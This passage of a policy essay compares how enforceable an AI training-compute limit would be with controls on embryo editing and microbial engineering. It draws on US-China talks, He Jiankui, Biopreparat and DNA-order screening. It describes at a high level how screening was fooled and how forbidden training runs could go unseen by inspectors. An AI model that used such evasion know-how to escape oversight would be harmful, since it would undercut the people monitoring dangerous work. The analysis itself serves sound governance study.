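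A former adviser to the US government on chip export controls raises another objection, about privacy. Uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can control it without watching the people who use the electricity. AI chips have countless uses, and the adviser spent months looking for a technical way to stop only the dangerous ones while protecting everyone else's privacy, but concluded that there probably isn't one. The adviser still supports some export controls and customer checks, but thinks stricter controls carry greater risks.

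A limit on training size partly avoids this problem, because inspectors only have to establish how much computation went into a model, not whether it is dangerous. With a limit of 5×10²⁶ FLOP, they could concentrate on very large blocks of work and ignore nearly all customers. With a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, they would have to examine many ordinary jobs, because the forbidden run might be a tiny fraction of a big site's work. Trusted computers that report only whether the work was legal would protect privacy at either level, but nobody has built a system that rival governments would accept. The adviser's objection is strong against the MIRI draft with today's technology and weaker against a high limit. It applies fully to any rule about what people may do with finished models.

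The adviser most fears the power such a system would give whoever controlled the world's computing, especially while many democracies are weakening. A government could use emergency controls to make its own rule permanent. Scher and colleagues accept that some of their measures could be abused, but consider the present course worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they argue, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. This is a good answer for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but for anyone who doesn't, the monitoring system would certainly increase state power to protect against a threat that is doubtful.

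The MIRI draft's restrictions on people go well beyond medicine controls. The MIRI team says researchers should know they risk arrest for forbidden work even if they move to a country outside the agreement, and that governments should discourage some of them from travelling to such countries. Plan A has no comparable ban on research, so Alexander's defence of its chip rules does not address the concern about restricting people.

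### Political will at the end of 2026

The United States and China talk about AI safety far more than they did in 2025, but neither has accepted a training limit. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that they also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents.

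Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global regulation that could stifle AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on security risks and keep AI under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that China's official account describes no specific safety mechanism. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He also said American laboratories had to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

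Xi has called for cooperation, but he also objects to the controls that give the United States its strongest hold over chips. At a conference in Shanghai in July, he said no single country should dominate AI and criticised the "overstretching" of national security, PBS reported. The United States has since tightened its controls. Bessent says Chinese companies are ordering few of the H200s they are allowed to buy because China is trying to build its own supply. The more it succeeds, the less effect a later threat to withhold chips will have.

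AI companies have gone further than governments in backing limits on AI. In June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should be able to block dangerous models. This went far beyond what Washington was seriously considering, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* applies this power to the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe, so the government would use it after training. In September Anthropic and OpenAI backed a slowdown. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called this a rare moment of agreement but warned that other forces were still pushing for speed.

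OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, went further on 30 November, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). They proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Inspectors can estimate FLOP from the number of chips and how long they run, but they could measure text prediction only once a model at least partly existed. An agreement among companies would also have no authority to enforce it, and a company that doubted its rivals would have a strong reason to leave.

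Plan A's supporters don't expect governments to adopt it soon. In the scenario, the plan stays outside mainstream politics until 2028 or 2029, when rapid AI progress has become too obvious to ignore. By then inspectors would have far more chips to find than today.

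## Why genetic engineering is harder to monitor

A three-month training run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs about $10 million worth of chips, and the largest runs need buildings that satellites can find. Genetic engineering needs only a room, ordinary laboratory equipment and materials that often cost less than a laptop, so an inspector has much less to look for. Yet only three genetically edited children are publicly known, all from one Chinese project whose leader wanted to publicise it. But the Soviet Union hid for about fifteen years the true size of a biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Biology is harder to monitor than AI, but its history suggests that people's willingness to break a rule depends at least as much on what they stand to gain as on whether others can see them.

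### Embryos and microbes

Editing human embryos and engineering microbes look very different to an inspector, but people who compare AI with genetic engineering often group them together.

Heritable editing changes the DNA of a human embryo, so the child carries the change in most or all of its cells and can pass it on. Ordinary gene therapy, which is legal, changes only some of a patient's own cells. Scientists usually edit embryos with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. Fertility clinics already inject single sperm into eggs with a very fine needle, and an embryologist can inject an editing mixture in much the same way. The mixture costs a few hundred dollars, the injection microscope tens of thousands, and a cycle of fertility treatment in the United States usually $15,000 to $20,000. All of this fits in a normal clinic, and the United States has about 450. But nobody can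 yet reliably make the right change in every cell without damaging DNA elsewhere.

Engineering microbes means changing the DNA of bacteria, viruses or yeast. Most of this work is harmless, and much of it, such as making insulin in bacteria, is useful. The fear is that somebody will rebuild or alter a dangerous microbe. A kit for editing harmless bacteria costs under $200, and a small laboratory with second-hand equipment might cost tens of thousands of dollars. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) puts a typical order of gene-length DNA at $70 to $210. In 2002, American scientists built the poliovirus from its published sequence in a project that cost $300,000. The materials would now cost less than $1,000.

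Skill is a bigger obstacle than money. IFP describes a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks doing laboratory work, some with help from mid-2025 AI models. The models didn't help much with the full set of tasks needed to build a virus, but those who used them did better on 16 of 17 individual tasks. Newer models may help more. A state that wanted weapons in quantity would also need factories and test sites, which are easier to see than one laboratory.

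### Asilomar

Biologists have limited their own research before, without inspectors. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew how dangerous the results might be. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk and that the most dangerous experiments should wait. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued similar guidelines in 1976.

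As far as anyone knows, scientists respected the pause, but it required little of them. The field was small, most laboratories depended on a few public funders, and researchers expected to do nearly all the postponed experiments within a year or two. The biotechnology industry barely existed, so few companies stood to lose money. Under the MIRI draft, an AI developer would have to give up its main business for decades, even while suspecting that a rival was continuing.

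The United States still controls risky biology mainly through funding. A policy from July 2026 treats some research on pathogens as too risky to pursue, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). NIH director Jay Bhattacharya wrote that researchers, institutions and funders would be accountable for assessing and reporting such work. This can work for people who need grants, but it provides no way to find those who don't.

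### The edited babies of 2018

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. The girls were already about a month old. Antonio Regalado of *MIT Technology Review* had found the project in a public register of Chinese clinical trials and published the story on 25 November. The Associated Press reported the births within hours, and He Jiankui released videos about them. A third edited child was born the following year.

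Chinese investigators concluded that He Jiankui had forged ethics documents. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Two colleagues received shorter sentences.

No inspector had noticed He Jiankui's experiment. He had recruited eight couples, worked with clinic staff and told several American scientists about his plans or the pregnancy, yet none of these people made it public. The story came out because he wanted recognition and had registered the trial and hired a publicist. A doctor who edited embryos without seeking credit would probably have gone undetected for much longer.

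A government could look for edited children, since the evidence stays in their DNA for life. It would have to compare each child with both parents, because an edit can copy a variant that other people carry naturally. American fertility clinics helped produce about 96,000 babies in 2023. At $500 per genome, testing all of them and their parents would cost about $144 million, less than half of what the White House requested for the agency that polices chip exports. There would be bigger difficulties than the cost, since few countries would accept compulsory genetic testing of every family that had used a fertility clinic, and parents could avoid it by going abroad for treatment.

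Despite this, nobody is known to have copied He in the eight years since. Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 of the 96 countries with a policy on the subject prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and none expressly allowed it. China made it a crime in 2021, punishable by up to seven years in prison. In Russia, the biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos for deaf couples, but the health ministry called the idea premature and no pregnancy is known to have followed.

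The rewards for editing embryos in secret are also small. Most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can already have a clinic test several embryos and choose a healthy one, so few need editing. A doctor who edits in secret gains no fame and can't advertise, but still faces ruin if the child is harmed. There may be secret cases, but eight years without a leak, a lawsuit or a boast suggests there are few.

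### Companies that want to edit embryos

Since 2025 several companies have begun to challenge this restraint openly. Stein (2026), in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, reports on Origin Genomics in New York, which hopes to show that the benefits of correcting disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks and was testing its method on cells in September 2026. Its founder, Cathy Tie, had co-founded a similar company, Manhattan Genomics, the year before. Another company, Preventive, started in San Francisco with about $30 million from investors including OpenAI's Sam Altman. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Preventive had looked at countries where embryo editing might be legal, such as the United Arab Emirates. The company says it will not try to produce a baby until research shows the method is safe.

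American law allows much of this research if it is privately funded. But since 2015 Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering any application to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, so companies cannot legally sell the treatment in the United States.

These companies are easy to monitor because they have to attract investors and eventually parents. They test whether the norm against editing will hold, rather than whether violations can be detected. If one of them persuades a government that editing is safe, ordinary legislation could end the ban. The companies also raise the reward for offering editing, since a clinic that could legally charge for it in one country would attract patients from others.

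### Biopreparat

Controls on microbiology have a much worse record when a state wants to cheat. The Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, producing or transferring biological weapons. Countries signed it in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975, a month after the Asilomar conference. According to lecture slides from the University of Maryland (2013), it was the only treaty to ban a whole class of weapons of mass destruction until the chemical weapons treaty more than twenty years later.

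The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system. A member who suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Negotiators worked on an inspection system from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected their draft. American officials argued that inspections would miss cheats while exposing the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories. AI companies would make the same complaint.

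The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme at about the time it joined the treaty. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* describes five military sites and nearly 50 research institutes and factories that worked under civilian cover. Many belonged to Biopreparat, which presented itself as a pharmaceutical organisation. Ken Alibek, once its deputy director, later said it had more than 30,000 employees. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls the Soviet effort by far the largest of its kind any nation has undertaken.

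Western satellites could photograph these buildings, but analysts could not be sure from the pictures what went on inside. The same tanks can grow microbes for vaccines, pesticides or weapons, and the Soviet Union needed vaccines and antibiotics. At some sites, weapons work went on alongside real civilian production.

Even after anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, outside experts disagreed about the cause. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a leak, but several prominent Western scientists found the Soviet account plausible. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992, and American and Russian scientists later confirmed the leak by mapping where the victims had been on the day it happened.

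The main breakthrough came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's leading institutes, defected to Britain. He revealed a programme ten times as large as American or British intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Alibek defected in 1992 and added much more. The two men's knowledge was also limited, since even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn about the highest-level decisions, according to the National Defense University.

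American and British experts began visiting some of the sites in 1991, but FAS reported in 2012 that outsiders still could not enter the most important ones. Fourteen and a half years passed between the treaty's start and Pasechnik's defection, about three times the average for the secret nuclear sites. The comparison is rough because Western agencies suspected for much of that time that a programme existed, but they didn't know how big it was, and suspicion alone did not stop it.

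### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order are the closest thing biology has to chip factories. A customer sends a sequence of the letters A, C, G and T, and the company makes the molecule and posts it. IFP and its partners looked at more than 200 places where a government could intervene, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and thought none as promising as these companies. Staff at Sentinel Bio, which funds screening projects, wrote the essay, so it is not a neutral source, but many governments and companies have reached a similar view.

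To screen a DNA order, the company checks who the customer is and uses software to compare the sequence with a database of dangerous ones. If the software finds a match, an expert looks at it and asks what the customer wants the DNA for. The company can then fill the order, refuse it or report it to the police.

*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the idea of screening every order for synthetic DNA to a proposal that the Harvard geneticist George Church circulated in 2004. Five companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed to screen all their gene orders. The US government published voluntary guidance in 2010.

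A DNA company can in one respect judge an order better than Nvidia can judge a chip sale, because the sequence often shows what the customer intends to make, while a chip can be used to train a model, run one for customers or do scientific calculations. Screening software can also protect trade secrets. The free SecureDNA system encrypts both the order and the list of dangerous sequences, then compares them without decrypting either. No comparable system is in use for inspecting AI data centres.

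In other respects DNA is much harder to control. About 200 companies make gene-length DNA, a third of them in China, a quarter in the United States and a ninth in the European Union. Up to five times as many make shorter pieces, which laboratories can join together. Someone who wants a second chip has to buy it, but a laboratory can copy a piece of DNA as often as it likes, so the supplier's only chance to stop it is at the first sale. Some people don't need a supplier at all, because dangerous microbes exist in nature and in laboratory freezers. IFP ranks securing access to live samples as comparably important.

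### What tests of screening found

Journalists and researchers have repeatedly bought DNA that the seller should have questioned. In 2006 *The Guardian* invented a company and had a 78-letter fragment of the smallpox genome delivered to a house in London. The fragment was harmless by itself, and companies at the time generally didn't screen such short pieces.

In the best-known test of DNA suppliers' screening, in 2024, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of MIT sent 38 companies disguised orders for gene-length DNA from which a specialist could reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus. Thirty-six were willing to supply it. The industry consortium, to which twelve of the companies belonged, called the test misleading. It said that its members had correctly screened both the DNA and the customer, and that the companies knew the orders came from prominent MIT laboratories.

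That objection has some force, because a company might treat a stranger differently. But an employee of a famous laboratory can also misuse DNA, and the disguise seems to have worked on most of the companies' software. IFP says unpublished tests developed with industry and government also found screening inadequate. IFP also had a short piece of the Ebola genome delivered to a shared office without being asked any questions.

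AI has made dangerous proteins easier to disguise, but updates to screening software have partly offset this. In October 2025 a team from Microsoft, several DNA companies and other organisations showed that AI could redesign dangerous proteins so that some screening tools missed them. The team also helped develop a software update, after which the tools missed only 3%, as Epstein and colleagues report. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, then tested four updated tools on shorter fragments of these designs. Two reliably caught fragments of only 50 letters, and the other two improved after further upgrades. These updates don't help when a company doesn't use the software.

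IFP wants more than 80% of companies to screen orders, and at least 90% to recognise dangerous ones in realistic tests. A simplified version of its model shows why the share of companies that screen matters. It assumes that buyers can't tell which companies screen, that screening catches nine in ten dangerous orders, and that half of the buyers whose orders fail give up or get arrested while the rest try again.

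| Companies that screen | Chance that one order succeeds | Chance that the buyer eventually succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 95% |
| 20% | 82% | 90% |
| 50% | 55% | 71% |
| 80% | 28% | 44% |
| 100% | 10% | 18% |

Raising screening coverage from 10% to 20% reduces the buyer's chance of eventually succeeding by only five percentage points, while raising it from 50% to 80% reduces that chance by 27. If the buyer does know which companies don't screen, even 99% coverage gives little protection. IFP therefore opposes publishing lists of companies that screen. It compares its approach to hidden tracking devices in cars, which deter thieves because thieves can't tell which cars have one.

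That reasoning works for crimes that harm a few people at a time. For a pandemic, 44% is frightening, although a buyer who succeeded would still need considerable skill to use the DNA. The same figure would be just as frightening for a limit on AI training if a single secret superintelligence could cause a catastrophe.

### Desktop DNA synthesizers

A laboratory can also make its own DNA with a desktop synthesizer, which costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Few laboratories have one so far. According to Carter's *Benchtop DNA Synthesis Devices*, central suppliers still produce nearly all synthetic DNA. The desktop machines mostly make short pieces, though manufacturers are working on making longer pieces.

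A laboratory with a benchtop DNA synthesizer can make DNA without showing anybody its order, so the machine has to screen the order itself. This problem and its solution are similar to those for an AI chip that stops without a valid permit. IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* reports that cryptographic methods can screen orders even on a machine with no internet connection. It also recommends screening sales of the chemicals the machines use, which would give the authorities another chance to notice a suspicious owner.

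Building these checks into new machines would cost much less than adding them to thousands already in use, and the same is true of AI chips. Yet IFP found nobody anywhere working full-time on securing desktop synthesizers.

### The rules in late 2026

For two decades, screening orders for synthetic DNA was largely voluntary. The Biden administration published a rule in 2024 that would have required researchers with federal grants to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screened orders. It was due to start on 26 April 2025, but President Trump withdrew it on 5 May and ordered a replacement within three months.

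The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, sets out its main provisions:

- Anyone with federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and desktop synthesizers from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must screen every order of 50 letters or more with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has checked.
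- They must also verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- New desktop machines must refuse any job that approved software has not cleared, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It is much stronger than the 2024 rule, which let suppliers certify themselves. NIST will also test suppliers by trying to get past their screening.

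The rule exempts private companies, privately funded laboratories and individuals, so a person planning an attack can avoid it by working without a grant. Wang (2026) reports several experts' criticisms in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal *Science*. Esvelt warns that buyers could still split an order into pieces too short for the rule to cover. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the rule omits desktop machines already in use, which manufacturers may offer to buy back but don't have to. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomes the move from voluntary screening to verification but doubts that NIST will have enough money to do the work in time.

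Under the rule, grant holders would also need a list of certified suppliers, and anyone who can see that list can work out which suppliers are not certified. Some of those suppliers will screen anyway, but the list would reduce the uncertainty that IFP's plan depends on.

Two bills in Congress would close most of these gaps by covering all sales in the United States. GEN's *Open Letter* (June 2026), whose signatories included Altman and the Nobel laureate David Baker, called for such a law. Large DNA companies want one too, because they lose business to competitors who save money by not screening. American chip companies, by contrast, opposed mandatory location checks.

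Rules elsewhere are mostly weaker or unfinished. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describe voluntary guidance in Britain and a stalled bill in New Zealand. The European Union's proposed law, which they expect to be adopted in 2027, would fine companies up to 5% of their worldwide revenue. China and India have no national screening policy, though large Chinese suppliers such as BGI follow the industry consortium's standard. In most countries the main legal tool is export control, which penalises a company only for sending dangerous DNA abroad without a licence (Beal and Alexanian, 2025, *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*).

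American rules can affect foreign suppliers because the United States buys 30 to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA. Mehta and Hopkins think requirements for the whole American market could affect about half of all orders, since foreign suppliers would want to keep selling there. That is well below the 80% that IFP is aiming for, and the November policy covers only part of the American market.

### The three cases compared

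| | Large AI training runs | Embryo editing | Engineering microbes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised inputs | AI chips with fast memory | Human embryos, an editing mixture and an injection microscope | Made-to-order DNA or a live sample |
| Number of suppliers | One main chipmaker for American designs, plus China's own industry | Hundreds of clinics in the United States alone, and many sellers of materials | About 200 for gene-length DNA and up to 1,000 for short pieces |
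| Physical footprint | From 40 servers (10²⁴ FLOP in three months) to 224 MW (5×10²⁶) | A room in a clinic | One room for a small project, factories for a large weapons programme |
| Proof after the fact | Weak: the model is a file and the chips keep no lasting trace | Strong if the family agrees to testing | Mixed: DNA may show engineering but rarely shows who did it |
| Trend in cost | Computing for a given result has halved about every 8 months | Materials are already cheap; making it safe is not | The cost of a small viral genome has halved about every 3 years |
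| Reward for cheating | Possibly commercial or military dominance | Small, and fame only if the doctor goes public | A weapon for a state or terrorist, though one that is hard to control |

### Is AI easier to police?

Genetic engineering is clearly harder to monitor than the largest AI training runs. Anyone violating a ban on those runs would need billions of dollars, a great deal of electricity and chips that very few companies can make. A regulator of microbes would have to watch hundreds of suppliers for a parcel worth a few hundred dollars. A worldwide ban on embryo editing that depended on inspecting fertility clinics would also be less enforceable than a training limit of 5×10²⁶ FLOP.

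AI training's monitoring advantage over genetic engineering is smaller at 10²⁴ FLOP. Forty servers fit in an ordinary building and look much like other servers, just as a weapons laboratory looks much like a vaccine laboratory. The $10 million cost still rules out most individuals, and chip sales leave a record, but a company or a government can get past both obstacles.

How easy an activity is to detect also doesn't predict very well whether people obey the rules on it. Only three children are known to have been born from edited embryos, although embryo editing is cheap and nearly invisible. Smugglers, meanwhile, have probably taken hundreds of thousands of AI chips into China, even though the chips are expensive and come from a handful of factories. The cases differ in an important way, because the Chinese buyers broke no Chinese law and few of them thought they were doing wrong. Doctors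 mostly accept the rule against editing embryos, whereas Chinese companies see the chip controls as a rival's attempt to hold them back.

The incentives differ as much as the attitudes. He Jiankui could gain a reputation only by revealing what he had done. A company that secretly trained a forbidden model could use it to write software or trade shares without telling anybody where the work came from, and a government could use it to plan cyberattacks. If a model might lead to superintelligence, the possible gain is far larger than a fertility doctor could hope for.

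A norm against large training runs could still help, because it would make engineers more willing to report their employers, and leading AI companies backed a slowdown in 2026. But such a norm would be harder to establish than the one against editing embryos, because a doctor who edits an embryo puts a particular child at risk, while a training run that passes 10²⁴ FLOP harms nobody by itself. An engineer may also honestly believe that the run they are working on is safe.

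Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, is the closer comparison for a great power. A foreign government may find a large data centre and still not know whether it is training a model, much as satellite pictures of a Soviet pharmaceutical plant didn't show what was in the tanks. Soviet leaders thought the weapons were worth the risk of breaking a treaty, and that risk was low because there were no inspections. Inspectors inside data centres would make cheating harder than it was for Biopreparat, but neither great power has agreed to admit them.

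The physical requirements that make AI training easier to monitor could also shrink. The cost of materials for a small virus fell by a factor of 300 between 2002 and 2026, halving roughly every three years. The computing needed for a given AI result has been falling more than four times as fast. If that continued, matching the result of a 10²⁴ FLOP run today would take only $1,000 worth of chips in about nine years, or in about 22 years at the slower rate estimated for small models. AI inspectors would then have too many cheap purchases to check, as biosecurity officials do today.

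Many biosecurity experts already plan for screening to miss some dangerous DNA. Gronvall calls screening only one measure among many and, as Wang reports, wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. IFP describes screening as a way to gain time until such defences are ready. A training limit could also gain time, but nobody yet has a defence against a hostile superintelligence, and it is unclear how long one would take to develop.
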